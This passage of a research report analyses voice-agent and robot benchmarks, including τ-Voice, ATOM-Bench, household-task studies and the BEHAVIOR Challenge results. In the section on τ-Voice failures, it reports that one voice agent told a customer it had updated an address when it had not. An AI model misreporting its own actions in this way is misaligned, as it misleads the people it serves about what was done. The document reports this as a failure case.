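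The drop from clean to realistic speech is a fairer measure of the effect of live conditions, because it compares each model with itself. It ranged from 5 to 14 points. On the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time. Accents lowered the three models' scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between models. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by 1, while turn-taking lowered OpenAI's by 14 points and xAI's rose by 4.

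Sharing a task with another person is hard for models even in text with no time pressure. *DuplexWorld* (2026) notes that text agents in an earlier benchmark scored 18 to 25 points lower when they had to guide a user than when they acted alone. Speech seems to add to the difficulty, at least for small models. On one task in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), text models working in pairs asked their partner a needed question in 68% to 90% of runs, while speech models did so in 16% to 39%.

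### How much the voice gap has shrunk

Voice agents improved quickly after these tests. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its update *𝜏-voice* that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast in April 2026. The tasks and grading stayed the same. Text models score about 85%, so the gap between voice and text fell from 55 points to 18. Sierra attributes most of the latest gain to reasoning inside the voice model.

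Wang and colleagues report that the best result on the public leaderboard by October 2026 was 81.7%, from GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra in the background. This was close to text models' earlier score of 85%, but text models had improved too. On the phone-company tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 99.3% in text, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, compared with 84.2% for GPT-Live-1 in live speech. That gap of about 15 points is approximate because LLM Stats collects scores from different sources. In the original test, the gap was 50 points between GPT-5 in text and the best voice model in realistic speech.

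The gap has clearly shrunk, but the cause is less certain. GPT-Live-1 can coordinate speech with background work, and GPT-6 Astra is also a much stronger model than those in the earlier voice agents. Giving GPT-6 Astra the same tasks in text would help separate the two effects. A result in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) suggests that model strength matters a great deal. In that paper's turn-by-turn version of the tasks, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 43.8%, almost the same as its 42.4% in live calls. The paper warns against comparing the scores directly because the two procedures differ, but removing the live conversation doesn't seem to have helped that model much.

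Harder live tests still leave much room for improvement. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 17.3% to 44.7% of calls, with Grok Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live-1 in the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* uses a revised version of τ-Voice, on which Phonic 1.1 leads with 82.8%. The company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* says that scores on the two versions are not comparable, so Phonic's score doesn't show progress over GPT-Live-1's 81.7% on the original.

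### More reasoning during a conversation

The same leaderboard also compares voice models when they reason less and when they reason more. Besides the simulated calls, people hold two live conversations with models whose names are hidden, then choose the model they prefer. These conversations involve simpler tasks than the simulated calls, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30. A higher Elo score means that people preferred the model more often. In each cell below, the first number is for less reasoning and the second is for more.

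| Model | Simulated service calls | Live tasks with people | Preference (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30% → 69% | 95% → 86% | 1063 → 927 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26% → 38% | 74% → 73% | 1078 → 1063 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 38% → 46% | 88% → 91% | 956 → 954 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 31% → 40% | 88% → 90% | 928 → 943 |

More reasoning helped all four models in the simulated calls, where the caller is patient. With real people on easy tasks, it made little difference to three of them and made Gemini 3.8 Live worse. The version of Gemini with less reasoning scored 136 Elo points higher, which under the usual formula means people would choose it about 69% of the time. A slow start probably isn't the main reason, since extended thinking delayed the model's first sound by less than 0.2 seconds in a separate test. Longer pauses later in a call could still be part of the explanation.

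Reasoning also doesn't reliably help a model recover after an interruption. *IHBench* (2026) scored voice agents separately on how well they advanced the task and how well they resumed the conversation. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's task score from 0.488 to 0.586, but it did not consistently improve recovery across models. GPT-Realtime-2 had the best task score, 0.728, which fell slightly to 0.702 at its highest reasoning setting.

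### Would faster hardware solve the problem?

If a model only needs more time, a faster chip should fix the problem. The Frogger results allow a rough test because they measure time in tokens. Hardware eight times as fast would let a model write 400 tokens in the time it now takes to write 50. That would raise the fixed-limit model's success rate from 24% to 97%. The model trained in a game that waits would rise only from 0% to 49%. Training for a game that keeps running raised success to 69% without faster hardware.

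Speed also matters when a user cancels a request. Wang and colleagues compared three models that had to recognise such changes before the old work finished. The fastest, JEV, typically took 0.30 seconds and stopped the old work in time in 150 of 224 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1.57 seconds and did so in 77 cases, and Gemini-3.5-Flash took 3.14 seconds and did so in 9. Faster chips would help the two slower models, but these models also missed the change or attached it to the wrong task more often than JEV did.

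Most failures in the original τ-Voice test had other causes. The three voice models already reacted in about one second. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls and found only 10 in which the agent's first serious error was to stop responding or run out of time. The first serious error was a logic error in 29 calls and misheard speech in 26. Agents often got a name or email address wrong even when the customer spelled it out, and one said it had updated an address when it hadn't. Faster hardware could reduce logic errors by allowing more reasoning within the same second, as the later gains from reasoning suggest, but it would help much less with misheard names.

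Deciding what to ignore is a separate skill. OpenAI's model in that test reacted fastest, in 0.90 seconds, and replied whenever it should have. But it ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people. Google's model ignored 54% of them but left nearly a third of the customer's turns unanswered. xAI's model interrupted customers 84 times per 100 turns.

A television in the background caused even more trouble in *VAmoS Part Deux*, where nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with one on. The set-up may explain part of this, because the researchers ran some systems without noise reduction. Response time does not explain which systems did well overall. Grok Voice completed the most calls with a median delay of 2.64 seconds, while a system built on GPT-4.1 mini answered in 1.96 seconds and completed the fewest.

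Even an instant answer can become wrong while an assistant is saying it. A version of Jarvis that watches video games might advise a player to attack just before a teammate dies. In tests where the facts behind such advice stopped being true while the assistant was speaking, it kept talking for a total of 9.9 seconds after its advice was outdated. When it rechecked those facts as it spoke, it stopped almost immediately. It still answered only about a quarter of questions about recorded games correctly, counting late and missing answers as failures.

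## Robot tests that score single skills and full tasks side by side

In ATOM-Bench, published in June 2026, Wu and colleagues tested five models on physical robots, using the 30 basic tasks the models had trained on and 24 combinations none of them had practised. Half the tasks used a one-armed robot and half used a two-armed robot. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 2,700 trials.

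### New combinations of practised skills

Some of the basic tasks test a physical skill, such as pouring beans into a bowl or standing a bottle upright. Others test whether the robot follows a detail in the instruction, such as a colour or the number of blocks to pick up. In one combined task, the robot must stand the green bottle upright on the right-hand tray, which requires one physical skill and attention to two details.

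In the table, the scores for skills and combinations include partial credit, while "completed" counts only full successes.

| Model | One arm: skills needed | Combinations | Completed | Two arms: skills needed | Combinations | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83.3% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 79.5% | 42.6% | 16.7% |
| Motus | 69.3% | 26.5% | 10.8% | 68.5% | 31.5% | 7.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 66.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 48.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
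| LingBot-VLA | 60.3% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 47.2% | 24.4% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 33.3% | 6.6% | 0% | 32.5% | 6.3% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues also calculate a "compositional failure share", which is meant to be the part of a model's failure that weak skills don't explain:

(skill score − combination score) ÷ (100 − combination score)

For π0.5 on the one-armed robot, this share is (83.3 − 30.4) ÷ (100 − 30.4), or 76%. The published figure is 73.7%, because Wu and colleagues calculate the share for each task and then average the results. On the two-armed robot, the same calculation gives 64%, and the published figure is 56.8%.

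These shares overstate the loss from combining skills, because the skill score is an average. Suppose a robot stands a bottle upright 30% of the time, picks the right colour 95% of the time and picks the right tray 95% of the time. The average is 73%, but the robot can't do the whole task more than 30% of the time. The product rule gives 27%. A robot that scored exactly 27% would have a compositional failure share of 63%, even though combining the skills had not made it worse at any of them.

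The real scores are uneven in the same way. On the one-armed robot, π0.5 fully succeeded in 46.2% of trials of physical skills and 94.3% of trials that tested a detail of the instruction. Multiplying the success rate for one physical skill by the rates for two details gives 41%, well above the 15.8% of combinations that it completed. On the two-armed robot, the same calculation gives 23%, and the actual rate was 16.7% (20 of 120 trials). The 95% interval for that rate is about 11% to 24%, which includes the 23% estimate, so failures on the separate skills could explain the whole result. Both estimates are rough because the combinations don't use every skill equally and the tests of details already include picking up and placing an object.

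Another difficulty is that the models had never been trained on the combinations. A robot may fail because its skills interfere with one another, or because it can't apply them to an unfamiliar request. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiarity by training a simulated robot on a limited set of two-step sequences. It completed 40.0% of attempts at those sequences, 15.0% at new ones that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% at entirely new ones. All three groups required two skills in a row, so much of the drop probably came from unfamiliarity.

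Rewording the instructions had a similar effect in ATOM-Bench. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for four basic tasks that π0.5 did well, it still succeeded in at least 90% of trials. When they paraphrased the instructions for a combined task that involved pouring beans from a brown dish, its successes fell from five in ten trials to two.

A stricter method, also used to measure the compositionality gap, counts only combinations whose parts the model can all do alone. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) used this method in *One Word, Different Action* to test four language models on scenes recorded with a real robot. One instruction asks for exactly two named objects and excludes a third. Three of the models failed some combinations despite handling each condition correctly alone, while Qwen2.5-7B solved all of them. The models only had to choose the objects, so the test doesn't cover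 movement.

### Every step of a household task

In Behavior-Skill (August 2026), Ma and colleagues used 50 simulated household tasks that the models had trained on, so the combinations were familiar. To test a single step, they replayed a person's demonstration up to the start of that step and restored the whole scene, including anything in the robot's grip. The model then took over, with twice as much time as the person had needed for the step.

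Ma and colleagues compared these results with attempts at the full task for three examples, using the same version of π0.5.

| Task | Steps completed from restored states | Q-score on the full task |
|---|---|---|
| Wash a baseball cap | 80.0% | 0% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Cook hot dogs | 69.0% | 0% |

Much of the contrast arises because an early failure can prevent the robot from attempting later steps. In the popcorn example, the robot got as far as the fifth of eight steps and never attempted the last three, although it might have been able to do them. If each of eight steps succeeds 75% of the time, the product rule gives a 10% chance of completing them all, so the popcorn result is not evidence that the steps interfered with one another.

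The three examples may also make the robot's separate skills look better than they usually are. In another test, Ma and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 on 12 tasks and ran each task ten times. On average, it completed 59.5% of the steps for washing the cap, 50.4% for popcorn and 49.8% for hot dogs. A robot can complete some steps and still get a Q-score of 0%, because the score counts only the conditions that must hold when the task is finished.

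Across all 50 tasks, GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5% of the steps, compared with 48.4% for the best version of π0.5. Both models were good at moving to a place and letting go of an object, but poor at opening lids, closing doors and pouring. These weak skills alone would make many of the tasks fail, even if every step began from a perfect position. Training the models on instructions for single steps instead of whole tasks raised their scores by about 6 points.

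Multiplying the 48.4% success rate across steps does not reliably predict success on full tasks. The benchmark divides 10,000 demonstrations into 235,492 steps, or about 23 per demonstration, and raising 48.4% to the 23rd power gives a success rate of about one in 18 million. But *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2025 competition on household tasks from the same collection completed 12.4% of them.

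The winner used a different system, but the calculation would be wrong even if the system were the same, because success rates differ widely between tasks and the average doesn't show this. Suppose every step succeeds 96% of the time in half of the tasks and 0.8% of the time in the other half. The average is still 48.4%. With 23 steps per task, the robot would complete 39% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an overall success rate of about 20%.

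One very weak step can have the opposite effect. When the task was to attach a camera to a tripod, the version of π0.5 trained on 12 tasks completed 58.0% of the steps, which was above average, but it almost never attached the camera. Its chance of finishing the task was therefore close to zero. A useful forecast requires the success rate of each step in the task and some measure of how often the steps fail together.

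### The handover problem

Restoring the correct state before each step removes a difficulty of full tasks, which is that a skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a state from which the next skill can't start. For example, the robot may reach the right room but stop too far from the radio to pick it up. Rui and colleagues call this a "semantic handoff" failure, and this report calls it the handover problem.

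In the popcorn experiment and nine other household tasks, Rui and colleagues had an agent choose the skills and a vision model check each result. The robot could retry a failed skill or go back to an earlier step. Across three runs of each task, it completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps.

Failures of individual skills can't easily explain such a low figure. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 tests, or 87%. If every step had that success rate and each run ended at its first failure, the robot would complete about 45% of the planned steps on average, even without retries. For popcorn, this calculation predicts 55%, not far above the 46% the robot achieved. For hiding Easter eggs, it predicts 44%, but the robot completed no steps in any of the three runs. The estimate is rough because some skills were less reliable than others, and because the person who scored the runs gave no credit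 for valid plans that differed from the reference.

Rui and colleagues then sorted 130 failed attempts from one round of the ten tasks.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The robot couldn't see its target or chose the wrong object | 37 |
| It stopped too far away for the next skill | 35 |
| It reached the object but failed to grasp or hold it | 31 |
| It reached a handle, switch or button but failed to operate it | 15 |
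| It put an object in the wrong position | 12 |

Only the 35 cases of stopping too far away are clearly handover failures, and even some of those may reflect weak navigation, which failed in 8 of 35 separate tests. At that rate, the 99 navigation attempts in this round would produce about 23 failures even from good starting positions. The failure categories come from the vision model's explanations. Two of the researchers confirmed 20 of the 21 failures they checked, but they didn't check whether the model had given the right cause.

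A stricter check before each handover helped a little. When the vision model accepted any position in the right area, the robot completed none of the ten tasks. When the target had to be within arm's reach, the robot made 25 more attempts to move into position and turned on the radio. This was one success in one round, so it could have been luck.

ManiUnit (October 2026) measures sensitivity to the starting position more directly. Wei and colleagues restored steps from the same collection of household tasks and then changed only the robot's position, either by moving its base about 10 centimetres or by changing the angles of its arm or torso joints. They rejected changes that made the step impossible to begin, such as one that made the robot drop an object.

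| Model | Skills tested | Original start | Base moved | Joints changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-PI | 21 | 60.1% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| StarVLA-GR00T | 21 | 63.5% | 51.3% | 28.2% |
| π0.5 | 7 | 80.0% | 65.8% | 53.0% |

For the two StarVLA models, moving the base cut success by 15% and 19%, and changing the joints cut it by about 56%. Wei and colleagues suggest that π0.5's success fell less because it had already trained on data from many robots. The joint changes were large, however, with the joint that moved most turning about 52 degrees in the median test. They chose these positions instead of recording where earlier skills had left the robot, so the results show how sensitive the models are to such changes but not how much a typical handover between skills lowers success.

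Zhang, Xiang and Chen used real handovers in their tabletop experiment. Returning the arm to its starting pose recovered most of the lost success. They then tested whether the remaining failures came from the appearance of the scene or from the objects themselves. Hiding the moved objects from the camera while leaving them in place made no clear difference. Putting the objects back raised success from 82.8% to 92.8% and cut collisions from 17.8% to 2.0%. The arm's pose therefore accounts for about 69 of the 84 percentage points lost, and the moved objects for 10.

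How much an earlier skill lowers the success rate depends on which skill comes next. After the robot had opened a drawer, five of nine other skills succeeded in at most four trials out of ten, while three still succeeded in at least nine. The open drawer lowers success only if it is in the robot's usual path.

These losses can be severe when several handovers follow one another. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) reports a group of three-skill chains in which the first skill succeeded in 88.5% of attempts, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. Tested alone, the skills succeeded 79% of the time on average. At those rates, about 37% of attempts should have completed the chain even if no two skills ever failed in the same attempt, so the skills' individual failure rates can't account for at least 29 percentage points of the failures.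 These were the worst chains in the benchmark, and the average loss was smaller.

One of the two main remedies researchers have tried is to train each skill to start from wherever the previous one ends. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) saves the simulator's state after each success and trains the next skill from those states. According to *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark of the same problem, the number of starting states can grow considerably as researchers add more skills.

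The other remedy is to restore a state that the next skill can handle. Zhang, Xiang and Chen recorded the space the robot moves through during each skill, then checked that space for obstacles before starting the skill. A routine of about 30 lines of code closed an open drawer in 98.6% of attempts, whereas asking π0.5 to close it worked once in 280 attempts. These checks and repairs, along with a better order of steps, raised success on chains of three or four skills involving drawers from 29.7% to 93.8% without changing the model's own skills.

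### Two errands at once

A robot can start every skill from a good position and still fail because it doesn't keep track of what it has already done. Wei and colleagues give an example from the popcorn task. The microwave door is closed both before and after the food goes in. The robot must open the door if the food is still outside and switch on the microwave if it is inside, but it may not be able to tell which to do from the camera image alone.

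In *RoboCasa-Mem*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated kitchen tasks around such situations. Two of them require the robot to keep track of two errands at once. In one, it must turn on the stove to heat a pan, inspect drawers while the pan heats, and come back to turn off the stove. In the other, it must turn on a tap, fetch a can, and return to turn off the water.

Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 and HMAP, their own system built on π0.5. HMAP adds extra information about the three-dimensional scene and a planner that keeps written notes about objects and unfinished jobs. Each system had 50 attempts at each task.

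| Errands | System | Finished either | Finished both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a pan and inspect drawers | π0.5 | 8% | 0% |
| Heat a pan and inspect drawers | HMAP | 62% | 0% |
| Run water and fetch a can | π0.5 | 40% | 8% |
| Run water and fetch a can | HMAP | 32% | 0% |

No run met the final success condition in either task, including the four in which π0.5 finished both errands.

Finishing both errands is harder than finishing at least one even when the errands don't affect each other, so the difference between the two success rates doesn't directly measure interference. If HMAP's chances on the stove and the drawers were independent, a 62% chance of finishing at least one would allow at most a 15% chance of finishing both. It finished both in 0 of 50 trials, which suggests that finishing one errand made finishing the other less likely, or that one was nearly impossible for the robot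 anyway. For π0.5 with the water and the can, independence would allow at most a 5% chance of finishing both, so its 8% rate gives no sign of interference. Chen and colleagues didn't test each errand alone, which would have helped separate these explanations.

The evidence for memory as a cause is stronger in tasks where the robot must recall a single fact. In one such task, the robot dispenses hot or cold water and later presses a button to report which one. HMAP completed this task in 86% of runs and π0.5 in 22%. Among runs in which the cup reached the serving area, HMAP reported correctly in 90% and π0.5 in 41%.

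A test on a physical robot gave a similar result. The robot had to take an object from a coloured container, turn around and put it in a container of the same colour. π0.5 picked up and placed the object in all ten trials but chose the right container in only two. HMAP placed the object in nine trials and chose the right container in eight. In a simulated version, adding only the planner raised the share of placed objects that went into the right container from 33% to 68%, so the extra scene information can't explain the whole gain.

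Memory also helped in *ChainVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model that carries information about its progress and current motion from one decision to the next. The model averaged 62.8% on memory-dependent tasks with that information and 1.6% without it. According to the paper, removing the information also changed how the model trained and ran, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

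### Weak skills, handovers and memory as causes

Chen and colleagues designed the RoboCasa-Mem tasks to require memory, but they caution that their scores don't fully separate forgetting from clumsy execution. In most ATOM-Bench tasks, the robot can see everything it needs, so forgetting is unlikely to explain much of the loss. No study here measures how often a robot fails an ordinary household task because it has forgotten something.

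A study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues makes it easier to compare failures in single skills with failures at the handover between them. They tested a model trained only on the separate skills, running each of 19 two-step tasks 20 times. They gave it the correct order and told it when to switch, which ruled out planning errors. The model completed the first skill in 133 of 380 runs, and went on to complete the second in only 10 of those 133.

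If the second skill had also succeeded 35% of the time, about 47 runs would have completed the task instead of 10. By this rough estimate, weak skills caused about 333 of the 370 failures and handovers caused the other 37. But those 37 runs are almost four-fifths of the 47 that could have succeeded. In the tabletop experiment by Zhang, Xiang and Chen, where skills worked 98% of the time on their own, handovers caused nearly all the failures. Handovers are therefore likely to cause a larger share of failures as skills improve.

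Training can address both causes at once. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their model from more varied starting positions, the first skill succeeded in 173 runs and both skills succeeded in 69, or 18.2%. Without the extra training, returning the robot to its usual pose between skills produced 36 such complete runs. Random changes to the starting positions during training produced only 16, so the positions had to resemble those the robot would encounter. The gain was smaller on a physical robot that was already doing better, where the same training raised average progress through 13 tasks from 75% to 80%, with five runs per task.

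Wei and colleagues found that improving a robot's individual skills also improved its performance on full tasks, though by less. They compared a version of π0.5 trained on complete demonstrations of two tasks, turning on a radio and picking up trash, with one trained on the separate skills. Success on the skills rose from 49.3% to 78.7%. When a planner switched between the two versions, full-task success rose from 4.0% to 18.0%. The gap between skill and full-task success widened from 45 points to 61, but full-task success rose from 8% to 23% of skill success. Some of the full-task improvement may come from the planner, which gave the robot more specific instructions at each step.

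## A household robot competition held in 2025 and 2026

The popcorn task comes from a collection that researchers also use for an annual competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Many teams attempt the same household tasks under the same rules, and 50 tasks appeared in both 2025 and 2026. The results therefore measure unusually directly how quickly robots are improving at long tasks, though only in simulation.

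### Tasks and scoring

The simulated robot has two arms, a mobile base and three cameras, one on its head and one on each wrist. The organisers' description, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), lists 100 full-length tasks for the second year, set in seven house-sized scenes. To complete a task, the robot may have to search several rooms, handle many objects with both hands, and cook or slice some of them. It must also remember what it has already done. Teams could train their models on 20,000 demonstrations (1,950 hours) that people recorded through teleoperation. People took just under six minutes per task on average, and the robot's time limit for each task was 1.5 times the average human time for that task.

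The organisers rank teams by Q-score, which is the share of a task the robot completes before time runs out. If the robot has to put five dishes in the sink and moves only three, its Q-score is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. When a goal has more than one solution, the score uses the solution that best matches the result, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

A robot can get a good Q-score on a task it almost never finishes. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026. In the team's own tests, the system had an average Q-score of 0.71 on sorting vegetables but sorted all of them in only 1 of 30 attempts.

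### Scores on the private tests

Teams first test their own systems on public layouts of each task. The organisers then run the top entries on private layouts to decide the final ranking. The table shows the official results on the private layouts for the top six teams in 2026 and the winner in 2025.

| Year and place | Team | Main method | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st | Robot Learning Collective | Vision-language-action model | 0.260 | 12.4% |
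| 2026, 1st | The North Star | Robot programs written by coding agents | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 2nd | IF1001 | Model that also predicts video | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 3rd | Cyber | Model that also predicts video | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, 4th | Anyverse | A²-MEAS, an action model with a supervising agent | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 2026, 5th | Autolab | A²-WLA, the action model in A²-MEAS | 0.495 | 30.9% |
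| 2026, 6th | XYRobot | Vision-language-action model with self-improvement | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The best full-task success rate nearly quadrupled from 2025 to 2026. The 2026 winner was a team from Huawei, and a Huawei team of the same name finished fourth in 2025 with 7.6%. Each 2026 score is based on 2,000 attempts (100 tasks in 20 layouts each), so the winner's 7-point lead is unlikely to be luck.

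The competition itself also changed between the two years, as He and colleagues set out.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| House-sized scenes | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations per task | 200 | 200 |
| Total demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Time limit, compared with the average human time | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Private layouts per task | 10 | 20 |

The shorter time limit made the competition harder, but the additional demonstrations gave models more to learn from. The new tasks were slightly easier, at least for the runner-up, whose system on public layouts completed 43.8% of attempts at the new tasks and 38.1% at the original ones. The 2025 winner had completed 11.2% of attempts at the original tasks on that year's public layouts, so easier tasks explain little of the improvement.

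The number of entries also rose, from 18 to 57, according to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese news report about the winning team. More entries make a higher top score more likely, so a single team's progress is a useful check.

### One team's progress on the original tasks

The 2025 winners entered again in 2026, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) compares their two systems. Both used a learned policy built on π0.5, where a policy is a model that chooses the robot's movements directly. On the 50 original tasks, the team's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. This is the most closely matched comparison between the two years, and the gain is much smaller than the rise in the winning score. But the 2026 policy had less time per task, and a single version handled all 100 tasks, whereas the team had needed four versions for 50 tasks in 2025.

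Longer training was the main change. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* reports that training on all the 2025 data took weeks, and that the model was still improving at that year's deadline. In 2026 the team trained it on about 200 million samples, roughly one pass through every frame of the demonstrations. The team also trained it on 50 more tasks, improved its design and fixed bugs, so Larchenko and colleagues don't attribute the gain to longer training alone.

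They also reviewed failures on ten of the tasks, where full success had risen from 20% to 36%. When a failure had several causes, they split it equally among those causes. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7, and those from the robot falling over from 7.2 to 4.5. Dexterity failures, such as being unable to pick up an object, stayed at about 30.

This suggests that the policy improved more at putting steps together than at the steps themselves. However, attempts that would once have ended early now reach more of the difficult grasps, so dexterity may have improved without reducing the number of failures. Ordering also improved partly because the team corrected the training data in 2026 by removing frames from after each task was complete. In 2025, those frames had often led the policy to stop too soon.

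The new policy also recovered from mistakes more often, although the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. For example, the robot dropped a beetroot, picked it up and continued. Larchenko and colleagues think training on more tasks gave the policy a wider range of actions.

Robots still struggled with unfamiliar layouts. The Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten 2026 layouts, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. The robot also scored zero on the other three, so the lower shelf may not be the only reason.

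### What raised the other leading scores

The runner-up used a world action model, which predicts both how the camera images will change and how the robot should move. He and his colleagues started with π0.5 and saw a substantial improvement when they switched to Cosmos 3, a world action model from Nvidia. They do not give matched scores for the two models. Model size may also have helped, because their version of Cosmos 3 has 16 billion parameters, several times as many as π0.5. They cite an experiment with another model in which training on video mattered more than predicting video while the robot worked.

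They then built other parts around the model. The table shows their results on public layouts.

| Version | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| One base model for all 100 tasks | 0.434 | 21.3% |
| With specialised versions for 17 groups of tasks | 0.494 | 26.9% |
| With the best setup for each task and specialised versions for four skills | 0.581 | 38.1% |
| Final system | 0.613 | 40.9% |

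He and colleagues made each specialised version by training a small set of additional parameters while keeping the base model fixed. Seventeen of the tasks start in the same kitchen. The researchers put each of these in a different group so that no specialised version had to learn several tasks that look alike at the start. They also trained four more versions, one each for picking up, placing, opening and closing, on examples from many tasks. A separate program estimated which skill the robot needed and switched to the matching version.

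The model also received images from one and two seconds earlier and an estimate of how far the task had progressed. The estimate helped a little. When He and colleagues replaced it with a clock, full success fell from 26.9% to 25.2%. On 24 tasks whose steps usually come at predictable points, estimating progress from the current skill raised success from 52.5% to 56.3%. The researchers didn't test the earlier images separately.

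The whole system succeeded almost twice as often as the base model alone. Better organisation explains only part of the gain, because the specialised versions for the 17 groups learned from additional data and took nearly as much computing to train as the base model. The private score of 41.2% suggests that choosing the best setup for each task from public results didn't inflate the public score, although the team submitted a slightly more complex version of the system.

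*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a similar rise for A²-MEAS on the public layouts. Its single shared model completed 27.2% of attempts, its specialised models completed 40.6%, and the full system, which adds a supervising agent, completed 45.4%. The agent contributed about 5 points of the 18-point gain, and the rest came before it was added.

That agent, a vision-language model, watches the robot and, after a failure, works out how to change the next attempt. In a test with a physical robot making coffee, a filter's ring could slip below the rim of the cup. Pushing the ring further down would jam it, so the robot had to lift it, realign it and lower it again. A trained correction module that used the history of the attempt raised the success rate after a failure from 14% to 94% at one filter step and from 8% to 82% at another, with 100 attempts in each condition.

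The private results give less support for the complete system. The entry listed as A²-MEAS completed 32.0% of attempts, far below the public result of 45.4%, and the entry listed as its action model alone completed 30.9%. A lead of about 1 point is little evidence that the supervising agent helped on the private layouts, though the submitted systems may have differed from the ones in the paper.

### Robot programs written by AI

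The winning team used language models mainly to build robot programs before the test. According to 网易, coding agents read the instructions for a task, looked at demonstrations and tried actions in the simulator. They then wrote a program that connected tools for recognising objects, planning movements and controlling the robot.

After each run, the agents compared the program's log with the video. A log might record a successful grasp while the video showed the object still on the table. The agents then changed the program, or the tool that had failed, and ran it again. They kept the changes that worked so they could use them in other tasks. The finished system chose between these programs and a vision-language-action model, depending on the task.

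The agents' parameters never changed, so everything they learned was stored in the programs and notes. People could correct the agents as the agents built the programs, so the winning score shows what the finished system could do, but not how much of it the agents developed without help.

### GPT-6 Astra as the robot's controller

Larchenko and colleagues gave a language model more direct control by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run 14 tasks from start to finish. They chose tasks that were hard for their learned policy. Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. When installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the policy scored 0.10. The runner-up's system completed that task in 2 of 30 attempts.

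Astra practised each task before the test, using layouts that the test did not include. It listed the hard parts, such as grasping an object or opening a door, and worked on them one at a time. It saved the scene just before a hard part, attempted that part, and checked which goal conditions it had met. If it kept failing, it compared its movements with human demonstrations, restored the scene and tried again. When an attempt worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements. It then attempted the whole task from the beginning and wrote instructions for later runs.

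The team froze the conversation and notes when practice ended and began every test with a fresh copy of them. During tests, Astra could no longer restore the scene or check the goal conditions. It had only the robot's camera images, depth measurements and joint readings.

Astra controlled the robot through three tools. One returned images and the robot's state, another gave the position of any point in an image, and the third moved the robot towards a goal, such as a new position for its hand. Astra chose the goals, and an ordinary controller worked out the joint movements needed to reach them, 30 times per simulated second.

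Early versions of these tools estimated positions from the images, and the robot missed grasps by centimetres until the team used depth measurements instead. In the team's experience, such changes helped more than rewording the prompts. *HexaShell* (2026) also reports a large improvement on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark. GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of attempts with the benchmark team's own agent and 69.9% with HexaShell's tools, prompt and control loop. The two tests used different layouts, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

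Brief help from Astra didn't work as well as giving it full control. In an earlier version, the learned policy controlled the robot while another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitored for problems and called in Astra for up to three short recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues found no gain they could attribute to the recoveries. The combined system scored zero in all eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. After a recovery, control returned to the learned policy, which couldn't do the step that required precision.

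The score of 0.639 is weak evidence of how Astra would do on an average task, because the team practised 27 tasks and kept the 14 on which Astra had done better in trials or the learned policy had scored about zero. The team also ran out of time, so it submitted only 106 of the 140 planned Astra runs. With those runs, its overall Q-score on the public layouts was 0.446 and its full-task success rate was 27.3%, which put it ninth. The organisers didn't test this entry on the private layouts.

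Astra's failures were mostly in physical control. It had trouble pouring, sometimes put objects down inaccurately and occasionally knocked them over. It could also get stuck repeating actions when a task looked finished but wasn't. Larchenko and colleagues blame most of these failures on limited practice, since the system had been working for only one or two days before the deadline.

### Language models on less selected tasks

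A team at SenseNova, a Chinese AI developer, tested GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks, so the result does not depend on which tasks were chosen. The team reports that Astra completed 37% of them, using notes the team had prepared from the demonstrations (He et al.). Astra attempted each task only once, so the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 47%, which is too wide to tell whether it does better or worse than the runner-up's trained system.

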